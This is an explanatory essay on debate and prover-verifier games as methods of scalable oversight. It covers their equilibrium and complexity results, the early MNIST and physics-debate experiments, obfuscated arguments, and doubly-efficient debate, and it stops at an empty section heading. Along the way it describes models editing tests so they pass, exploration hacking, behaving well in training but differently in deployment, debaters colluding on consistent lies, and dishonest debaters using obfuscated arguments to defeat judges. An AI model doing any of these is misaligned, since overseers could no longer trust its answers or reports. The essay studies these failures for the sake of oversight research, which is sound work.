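# Debate and prover-verifier games: what equilibrium arguments have given AI safety, and who produced them

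## Games, equilibria and the oversight of AI systems

Debate and prover-verifier games are methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In a debate, two AI models argue over an answer and a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, picks the winner. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes a solution, and a weaker model (the verifier) decides whether to accept it. Both are forms of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback on a stronger AI system's work. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, a group in Toronto introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, and theorists were still publishing new versions of debate in October 2026. All of these methods rely on the game-theoretic argument that, under the right rules, an honest answer earns the highest reward.

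### The missing reward

Developers train modern AI models partly by reward. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is easy when a machine can do it, for example by checking the numerical solution to a maths problem or running tests on code. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count rewards of this kind among the main drivers of recent progress, but point out that they get harder to design as tasks get broader. Their example is an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The instructions would be loose, many small decisions would have several defensible options, and some requirements would go unstated, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the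 result. Flawed scoring can also teach models to cheat. In slightly misconfigured coding environments, models have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty spread to tasks unrelated to code.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example of how a game could help a human judge a code change too large to read. One model writes the code, and a second model, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first model defends the code by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The human then only has to settle which version the live system runs, and the answer decides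 the reward for both models.

Whether rewards of this sort teach honesty depends on the protocol, the rules that set who speaks when, what the judge sees, and how the rewards are split. The designer looks for rules under which honesty is each player's best strategy, and then trains the players under those rules. Economists have long studied the general problem, which they call mechanism design. The Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* page describes it as finding the best rules of the game for a given objective. For example, an auctioneer may want rules that lead bidders to reveal what a painting is worth to them.

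### Best strategies, and who moves first

"Best strategy" can mean several things, and the differences matter for what follows. A small game from Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) shows them. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

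Suppose both players choose at the same time. Up earns the row player more than Down in either column (1 rather than 0 in Left, 3 rather than 2 in Right), so Up is a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. The column player has no dominant strategy, because Left is the better reply to Up and Right is the better reply to Down. But the column player can work out that the row player will choose Up, so it chooses Left, and the row player earns 1. The pair (Up, Left) is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own.

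Now suppose the row player can commit to a move first, visibly and irrevocably. If she commits to Down, the column player does best with Right, and she earns 2 instead of 1. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits, expecting the follower to reply as well as it can. The commitment must be binding. If she only announces Down, she will want to switch to Up and earn 3, and the column player knows this, so the outcome is (Up, Left) again. She can do better still by committing to a lottery. If she plays Up with probability 49 per cent and Down with probability 51 per cent, Right is still the column player's better reply, and she earns 2.49 on average.

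The order of play matters just as much when the players are neural networks. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier adapts to that strategy and extracts any information in the prover's messages. Under the paper's loss function, the prover then does best by sending messages that carry no information, which makes the game useless. If the verifier moves first under the same rewards, committing to a way of checking before it sees the particular problem, the prover can do no better than to supply sound proofs where they exist.

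Whether the checker should lead depends on the game. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the player making the argument leads and its opponent follows, because their proof builds the opponent's winning strategy from the arguer's, which must be fixed first. The order matters even though the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is exactly the other's loss). Conitzer notes that Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide in two-player zero-sum games, but that result assumes players can randomize however they like over a fixed list of moves. It doesn't address how much computing a good reply takes, which is most of the difficulty for AI models of similar strength.

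A Stackelberg guarantee of this kind is therefore weaker than a guarantee that honesty is dominant. It ensures only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may be complicated and may differ each time. If honesty is dominant, a single honest strategy works against everything the opponent might try. Li and colleagues add that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice. That is plausible, since a model with a dominant strategy does not have to adapt as its opponent changes, but it is a claim about training that no theorem about equilibria can establish.

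### One honest equilibrium is not enough

A game can have several equilibria, so a designer who has found a good one cannot be sure the players will reach it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design gives the example of double auctions, which tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade. The economist Eric Maskin gave the first general treatment of the problem in 1977. The resulting field, implementation theory, studies when a designer can write rules whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the desirable ones.

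Prover-verifier games have a bad equilibrium when both sides choose at once. Suppose the prover sends worthless proofs and the verifier ignores whatever it receives. The prover gains nothing by writing better proofs, since the verifier would ignore them too, and the verifier gains nothing by reading worthless ones. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even if an excellent method of proof is available to both.

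In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, so neither debater can be stuck in a worse equilibrium than another. But equal payoffs do not imply equally true answers. If no opponent can expose a false answer and no judge can spot it, it may get the same payoff as the truth, and two models can settle on it with neither having a reason to switch. This is why Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, stated their hope for honesty as one about *all* Nash equilibria of the game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise define success to require that the answering model be right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. Since training never reaches an exact equilibrium, a useful theorem must also cover approximate equilibria.

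### Proofs as conversations

These protocols also come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*, a conversation between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and an honest verifier with limited computing power. The verifier asks questions until it is convinced or gives up. The system must meet two conditions.

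*Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a correct claim when the prover defends it honestly, and *soundness* means that it rejects an incorrect claim however cleverly the prover defends it. A verifier can trivially achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. Completeness requires only that one good prover exist, but soundness must hold against every possible bad prover, so it is much harder to test by experiment. Classical proofs allow a small probability of error, and the requirement has to be loosened further for language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) define soundness only against provers from the same family of models, then test an approximation of that definition.

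Three classes of problem come up repeatedly in the theorems, all of them concerning yes-or-no questions.

- P contains the problems a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Testing whether a number is prime is an example.
- NP contains the problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the evidence was to find. Take a long logical formula and ask whether any assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Finding one may take an enormous search, but anyone who has one can show it and the check is quick.
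- PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the running time is astronomical. Whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is such a problem. No short piece of evidence obviously settles it, because a winning move has to survive every reply, and every reply to the answer to that reply.

The connection with oversight comes from treating the human as a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a human can solve problems in P without help, and problems in NP by checking evidence supplied by a machine. Irving and colleagues showed that a human who judges an ideally played debate can solve problems in PSPACE. Classical interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks a single prover random questions, also reach exactly PSPACE.

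These results assume players with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call them analogies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. No physical machine is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as anything in NP), let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When an AI system appears to do so, as with protein structures, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that actually occur. If so, an AI system's advantage over its supervisor lies largely in what it has learned, which complexity classes don't measure. The objection doesn't invalidate the theorems, but it weakens the inference from "debate reaches PSPACE" to "debate can supervise very capable models".

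### From theorem to safe model

Suppose someone has proved that a protocol has only honest equilibria. How far is that from a model one could safely use? The most careful answer so far comes from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. With the quality of the judge pulled out as a step of its own, the argument needs four things to hold:

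1. The equilibrium is honest.
2. Training reaches it.
3. The judge behaves as the theorem assumes.
4. The behaviour persists in use.

Mathematics can settle the first question, at least for an idealised game. The proof must also account for the computational limits of real models, because an honest debater cannot use a strategy that would take centuries to compute.

Training may not reach the equilibrium. Lechner and colleagues point out that the existence of a winning honest strategy does not imply that the debaters can find it. Training adjusts a model in small steps and can stall in a local equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps although a large one would. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument.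 Buhl and colleagues want evidence that a model is not passing up such rewards, but write that nobody yet knows how to get that evidence robustly.

Theorists usually represent the judge by a *human-judgment oracle*, which stands in for a person and answers small questions correctly, at a cost per question. Real people make mistakes, and in large-scale training a model that imitates people would do most of the judging, which adds a second source of error. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training but worry about systematic ones, such as a weakness for a certain kind of bad argument. For any constant *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes when every verdict is right, but on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes when *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the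 learner's error rate can fall to the rate of bad feedback. Lechner and colleagues assume worst-case errors, so their result does not refute the hope that random errors cancel out, but it does show that a few wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes even when the judge is nearly always right.

The last step concerns what happens after training. A model may meet situations unlike any it trained on, or it may have deliberately behaved well in training and then act differently in use. Buhl and colleagues therefore continue the debates throughout deployment and keep training the model on the results. Some errors will still get through, so they also require a setting that can tolerate them. Their agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. If the agent takes 1,000 actions at an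 error rate of 1 per cent, about ten bad actions are expected, and the developers would have to show that ten bad actions, chosen to be as harmful as possible, could not do serious damage. This part of the argument fails where a single bad action could be a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the format of alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to manage hazards over a system's whole life. The alignment versions mostly try to justify a system after someone has built it. I think most engineers would call this complaint fair, but the four conditions still apply, because an argument from equilibrium to safety needs all of them in whatever document it appears.

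### Who deserves credit for what

AI laboratories employ game theorists, but complexity theorists and other university researchers wrote much of the work on debate and prover-verifier games, outside both game-theory and alignment teams. Here, a game-theory team is a group in an AI laboratory whose main subject is games, equilibria or multi-agent learning, and an alignment team is a group whose stated task is to make AI systems do what people intend.

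People can also earn credit for three different contributions. One is proposing a protocol, which means inventing the rules and explaining why they might favour honesty. Another is proving its properties, namely completeness, soundness, the kind of equilibrium and the computation each player needs. The third is training models with it and reporting the results. These contributions take only partly overlapping skills, so someone can propose a good game without being able to prove much about it. A proof can also be correct even if no one ever manages to train models on the game.

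Sometimes one paper does all three, as Anil and colleagues' did on small tasks. Kirchner and colleagues started from that game, changed the rewards, proved a related theorem and trained language models from the GPT-4 family. They worked in OpenAI's Superalignment Games team, whose name fits both labels above. Affiliations can also mislead in the other direction. The prover-estimator paper's first three authors worked at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but the other three, from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and repaired an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

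## AI safety via debate: the 2018 proposal from OpenAI

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published the debate proposal in May 2018, while working at OpenAI. They came up with it while trying to understand amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Amplification requires someone to think of the right subquestions. In debate, a second model does this, and it is rewarded for finding the weak point in the first model's case.

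### The rules

The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The debaters receive zero-sum rewards based on the verdict.

A single model can play both sides through self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs of the time. The opponent then improves as the model does, and the two sides stay equally strong. Equal strength matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Irving and colleagues expected that a model imitating people would judge most of the games.

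Unlike in school debating, nobody assigns the sides. The debaters may give the same answer, and the hope is that at equilibrium both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The scoring also differs. A school debater loses marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, but in the 2018 game a debater can ignore nine good points and should win if they successfully attack the tenth, however persuasive the other nine were. This rule lets a short debate stand in for a very long argument, because the debaters only have to follow the most contentious line through it. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find the rule unnatural and still believe a debater who made one moving point and one misleading one.

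### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the picture shows a dog, has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal to the judge.

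OpenAI put a version of this game online for human players, in which each debater could reveal only one pixel per game. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how the game worked. Telling cats from dogs is a favourable case for debate, though, because the judge already knows what both look like. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could expect debate to work for cats and dogs but still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions.

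Most of the doubts Irving and colleagues raise concern the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, so a judge who starts out believing the lie may stay convinced. This is more likely because one debate follows only one line of argument, which may rely on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The judge may also know far less about the subject than the debaters. Suppose one debater says that a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at a particular lemma. The debate then has to continue until the dispute comes down to one inference that the judge can check, perhaps without knowing what most of the words in it mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether a debater could get such a judge to accept a flawed step.

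Debate may also be poorly suited to judgments that depend on weighing several considerations together, because a debate focuses on one. If the considerations simply add up, one debater can state the total and the other can challenge any part of it. It is less clear what happens when they combine in subtler ways. Irving and colleagues also concede that training a very capable model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but this seems to make matters worse. Without a definition of honesty to apply in advance, the two models could collude on a consistent set of lies. They think experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well enough for honesty to win.

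### One path through a tree of claims

When an argument breaks down into smaller claims, the judge doesn't have to check all of them. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, uses the example of counting the prime numbers up to 20. The correct answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but a dishonest debater might say nine.

To defend nine, the dishonest debater has to split the count by range, for example into five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater knows that the second count is right and objects to the first. The dishonest debater then has to split the five, and claims three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater objects to the two, and the judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10 directly.

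| Range in dispute | Dishonest count | Honest count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 |

Only 7 is prime between 6 and 10, so the honest debater wins the debate, and the judge has checked five numbers instead of twenty. The method works because if two counts add up to a wrong total, such as nine when the true total is eight, at least one of them must be wrong. The same holds at every level below. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers comes down to a single number in about 20 rounds. But the honest debater needs to know the true counts to pick a half with a wrong count every time.

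### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The same halving works for computations. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with limited memory, but the running time may be extremely long. A computation could run for 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the contents of its memory at any one moment would still be short enough to write down in a single statement.

A dishonest debater claims that this computation ends in "yes" when it really ends in "no". The honest debater asks for the contents of memory at the halfway point. If the reply is wrong, the first half of the computation contains an error; otherwise the second half does, because correct steps from a correct midpoint cannot lead to a wrong ending. The honest debater names the faulty half, asks for the contents of memory at its midpoint, and repeats the process. After 300 rounds the two sides are disputing a single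 step, and the judge checks whether the computer's rules allow it. If the true answer had been "yes", the debater claiming it could have given correct memory contents at every midpoint, and a challenger would have found no error.

A judge who only checks one model's evidence is limited to NP. Without an opponent to pick out the faulty half, the judge cannot narrow 2³⁰⁰ steps down to one. Debate's limit is exactly PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues note that a computer can work out who wins any such game by trying the possible moves and backtracking, which takes only as much memory as one transcript.

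In their prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the mathematics behind the proposal, the study of arguments between all-powerful provers, to 1981 work by the computer scientist Ashok Chandra and colleagues. Irving and colleagues then interpreted the judge as a person and the provers as models in training.

The halving game shows why the theorem needs debaters with unlimited computing power, as well as a judge who makes no mistakes. In the first round, the honest debater has to know what the computer's memory contains after 2²⁹⁹ steps in order to name the faulty half. The number of rounds and the judge's work are manageable only because the debaters do all the hard computing.

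The halving argument also requires the computation to be deterministic. If each step involves some randomness, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question repairs the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game, especially where small changes have large effects.

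*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read, and shows that the number can be small. One debater writes out an entire computation, and the other points to one step that it claims is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, the judge reads the pointer, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, that is at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

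The debaters can treat the judge's own reasoning the same way, with one writing it out and the other pointing to an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the judge can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Reading so little matters because human attention is one of the most expensive parts of training. The proof doesn't limit how hard those bits are to understand, and it still relies on all-powerful debaters.

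### The digit experiment

Models in 2018 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that they had trained in advance to identify a digit from four or six random nonblank pixels. On random pixels, the network was right 48.2 per cent of the time with four and 59.4 per cent with six.

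In the debate, both players saw the whole image. The researchers made one player honest and the other a liar. Each player first named a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, up to the limit of four or six. They couldn't falsify a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The player whose digit got the higher score from the judge won, so the debate's accuracy was how often the honest player won.

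| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The jump from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent is the result people usually cite, but it somewhat overstates how much debate helps. On random pixels the judge chooses among ten digits, while in the main version of the game it compares only two. The last column is a fairer comparison, because there the judge considers all ten digits and the liar wins whenever the judge picks any wrong one. In that version, debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The main version was harder on the honest player in one respect, since the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. The honest player still did far better in the main version,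 which suggests that making the liar commit to one lie in advance helps the honest player a lot.

The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which only let players reveal pixels with ink in them. An honest player therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where the 8 would have ink.

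A search program, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves in this experiment, simulating 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows that honesty usually wins when both sides play almost perfectly, but not whether training would produce such play. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues chose this advantage in information as a stand-in for better reasoning, which they could not test at the time. As a result, the experiment did not include questions too hard for the debaters, and debate later had problems with such questions.

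### Human debates on physics problems

Beth Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in 2019. They reasoned that rules that couldn't get helpful answers out of human experts would probably also fail with models that know more than their supervisors. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems with little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Barnes and her colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. They chose such a high target because a small improvement over some baseline wouldn't show that honesty had a clear and systematic advantage.

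Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced fixed rounds in which the debate narrows to one disputed claim, as in the prime-counting example.

The next problem was that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguity. In the iceberg debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice with its air bubble or the ice alone, and a dishonest debater could switch between the two depending on which part of the argument was attacked. The same trick works with prime numbers. If someone claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10", the claim is true if the range includes 5, but then 5 gets counted twice in the total. To stop this, Barnes and colleagues added *cross-examination*. A debater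 can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, without access to what was said later, and quote any inconsistent answers to the judge. Saving such a copy is easy with a model, but human debaters had to approximate it by going back and replaying rounds. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose supporting evidence may be exponentially long.

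These changes did not help with a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes played both sides herself. She was confident that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one jet would go farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so the dishonest side could win with this one.

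### Obfuscated arguments

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the problem was general. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct this kind of argument for every physics question they had been studying. They called these *obfuscated arguments*. Such an argument contains a few errors among many steps, and neither debater knows where the errors are, although both may know that the conclusion is false.

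Their recipe is for a debater who has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), and anyone unsure about A can't tell which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four assertions, again with exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, still with only one false, and the honest debater can say only that each has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

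The prime-counting debate fails in a similar way when the ranges are too long for the debaters to count. Suppose they can count primes exactly in short ranges but only estimate in longer ones. The dishonest debater adds eight to the true total and, at each split, divides the excess evenly between the two halves. After ten splits there are 1,024 short ranges, and at most about eight of them contain an error. An honest debater who chooses halves at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching one of those, and so usually ends up disputing a correct count.

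The standard example of an obfuscated argument concerns whether a number is prime. There are quick ways to show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. By a theorem of Fermat's, if *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't find its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable test based on the same idea, is fast even for numbers hundreds of digits long. But no known algorithm can factor numbers in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, and the RSA encryption system depends on factoring large numbers being infeasible.

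Now let *x* be the product of two secret, randomly chosen primes of about 300 digits each. The dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime. In the strategy Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor of *x*. This would fail for a small number like 91. Its smallest factor must be below 10, so the intervals might be 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9, and the honest debater could find with a few divisions that the claim about 6–7 is false. For *x*, there are about 10³⁰⁰ candidates. Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, so both know that *x* has a factor and that at least one interval claim is false. But to identify a false claim, the honest debater would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and continuing to choose correctly as the intervals shrink would amount to factoring *x*.

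If the dishonest debater always splits the range so that both halves look equally likely to contain a factor, narrowing it to one number takes about 1,000 rounds. An honest debater who guesses each time has about one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of reaching a factor, so in practice the debate ends at a number that doesn't divide *x*. The judge does the division, finds that the dishonest debater's last claim is correct, and wrongly declares that debater the winner.

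The only assumption of the PSPACE theorem that fails here is unlimited computing power. A thousand rounds is feasible, and the judge has only one division to check. An honest debater with unlimited computing power would factor *x* at the start and choose correctly in every round. A real debater can't do that, while the dishonest debater needs almost no computing to divide a range into intervals. So for debaters with ordinary computing limits, lying can be much easier than refuting a lie, the opposite of what the proposal assumes.

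The honest debater can also make its own argument, by running the primality test and proving that the test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano point out that the dishonest debater can respond to this proof just as the honest one responds to the intervals, by saying that one of the steps must be wrong but that it can't tell which. The judge then faces two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake. A few spot checks won't tell the arguments apart, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

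Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime example would make a real debate fail. An honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas a mistake in a short proof should be easy to spot. They worry more about the physics arguments, where the honest debater has no such difference to point to. An experienced physicist may sense that an argument approaches the problem in a strange way, but that sense comes from having solved many problems and is difficult to defend step by step to a layperson.

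Irving and others had suggested years earlier that good play might take more computing than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano observed that people can often create such situations in plain language, on ordinary questions. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and they were less sure how useful obfuscation was in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other tricks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and call obfuscation a likely "attractor state in some settings", meaning that training would tend to drift towards it. That is plausible, since training rewards whatever wins. But the debaters in these experiments were people trying to break the rules of a game, and nobody had yet seen a model learn the strategy through training.

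The theoretical loss is clearer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also flip coins. In practice, this limits debate to arguments that are short enough to check for a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Doubly-efficient debate later had debaters write out the whole argument, while prover-estimator debate kept the recursive splitting and required arguments that tolerate small errors.

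## Doubly-efficient debate: honest debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power, and the factoring example shows how debate can fail without it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) gave protocols in which the honest debater does little more computation than the task takes and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge must answer doesn't grow with the length of the task. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the work of the honest debater and the judge.

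The motivating example is a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only people can judge whether a passage means what it should. But paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

### What counts as a cost

The human-judgment oracle takes a yes-or-no question and returns the answer in one step. A task is a program, possibly written in ordinary language, that can consult the oracle. Suppose a researcher asks for a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. The statistics are mechanical, but the program asks the oracle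 whether a study has a clear flaw.

The debaters and the judge can all consult the oracle, but in different ways. A debater predicts what a person would say, using what it has learned about human judgment. The judge asks actual people. Only the judge's questions therefore use up human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues track three costs:

- the honest debater's computing time, compared with *T*, the number of steps in the task;
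- the judge's computing time;
- the number of questions the judge puts to people.

One debater always argues for "yes" and the other for "no", unlike in the 2018 game, where each debater chose its own answer. An honest debater must be able to win when it argues the correct side, whatever the opponent does. People take part only in training. When the model is in use, the debate still runs, and the developers trust the first debater's answer unless the second objects.

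### One step out of a million

In the basic protocol, every question to the oracle has one fixed answer. The debater arguing for "yes" is called the writer here, and its opponent is called the critic.

1. Both debaters receive the input and the program.
2. The writer writes out the result of every step, including its predictions of what people would say.
3. The critic points to one step that it claims is wrong, and to the earlier results that this step uses.
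4. The judge checks that step alone, asking people at most one question. The writer wins if the step is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

If the true answer is "yes", an honest writer runs the program correctly and leaves no wrong step for the critic to find. If the true answer is "no", a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain an error. An honest critic can find it by running the program and comparing the two transcripts. At the first step where they differ, the writer's earlier results are correct but the step is wrong, so the judge will see the mistake. Obfuscated arguments don't work here because every step is small enough for a person to judge, and the critic can predict that judgment.

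The theorem covers any program that runs in *T* steps. Both honest debaters need time proportional to *T* log *T*, where the logarithm comes from tracking positions in a long transcript. The judge's time is proportional to the length of one question times log *T*. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the debater on the correct side and always wins.

For a task of a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, the work looks like this:

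| | In general | For a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Runs the program once and writes out each step | 1,000,000 steps, with bookkeeping on 20-bit positions |
| Critic | Runs the program once and compares | The same |
| Judge | Reads the critic's pointer, the disputed step and the results it uses | A 20-bit pointer and a few results |
| People | Answer at most one question | 1 question |

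If each step required a one-minute human judgment, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to check the whole transcript, but only a minute to judge the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judges who must read the whole debate. It uses the halving game from the PSPACE proof, so a million-step task takes about 20 rounds, and the judge reads about 20 snapshots of the computer's memory. The debaters can play it honestly because *T* is small enough here for them to run the program.

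The protocol also works when nobody supplies a plan. The writer then proposes its own solution with an argument for it, and the program checks each step of the argument. The theorem limits the time an honest debater needs to defend a solution it already has, but not the time needed to find one.

### Could one model do it alone?

Classical interactive proofs need only one prover and no critic, but Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that these results require a complete mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has one for human judgment, which the judge can only consult as a black box. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-prover method handles every computation that consults a black box. If the verdict depends on every one of a million human answers, a judge without a critic has to check them all. If only one answer were wrong, checking 300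 at random would give about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that the verdict stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Suppose the verdict can withstand errors in 1 per cent of the answers. A dishonest prover then has to falsify more than 1 per cent to change it, and 300 random checks will find an error about 95 per cent of the time. In one of their protocols, the prover first commits to all its answers cryptographically, so it can't change them after learning which ones the judge will check. The researchers think robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a verdict that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much.

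They also object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. The objection about ability applies to the 2018 version but not to this theorem, which only needs an honest debater that can carry out the task. The objection about truthfulness is more serious, because the judge checks only what the critic points to and will miss an error the critic doesn't mention. The theorem shows that a critic who stays silent about an error loses a game it could have won. That is a reason to expect training to discourage silence, but it doesn't guarantee it.

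### When people disagree

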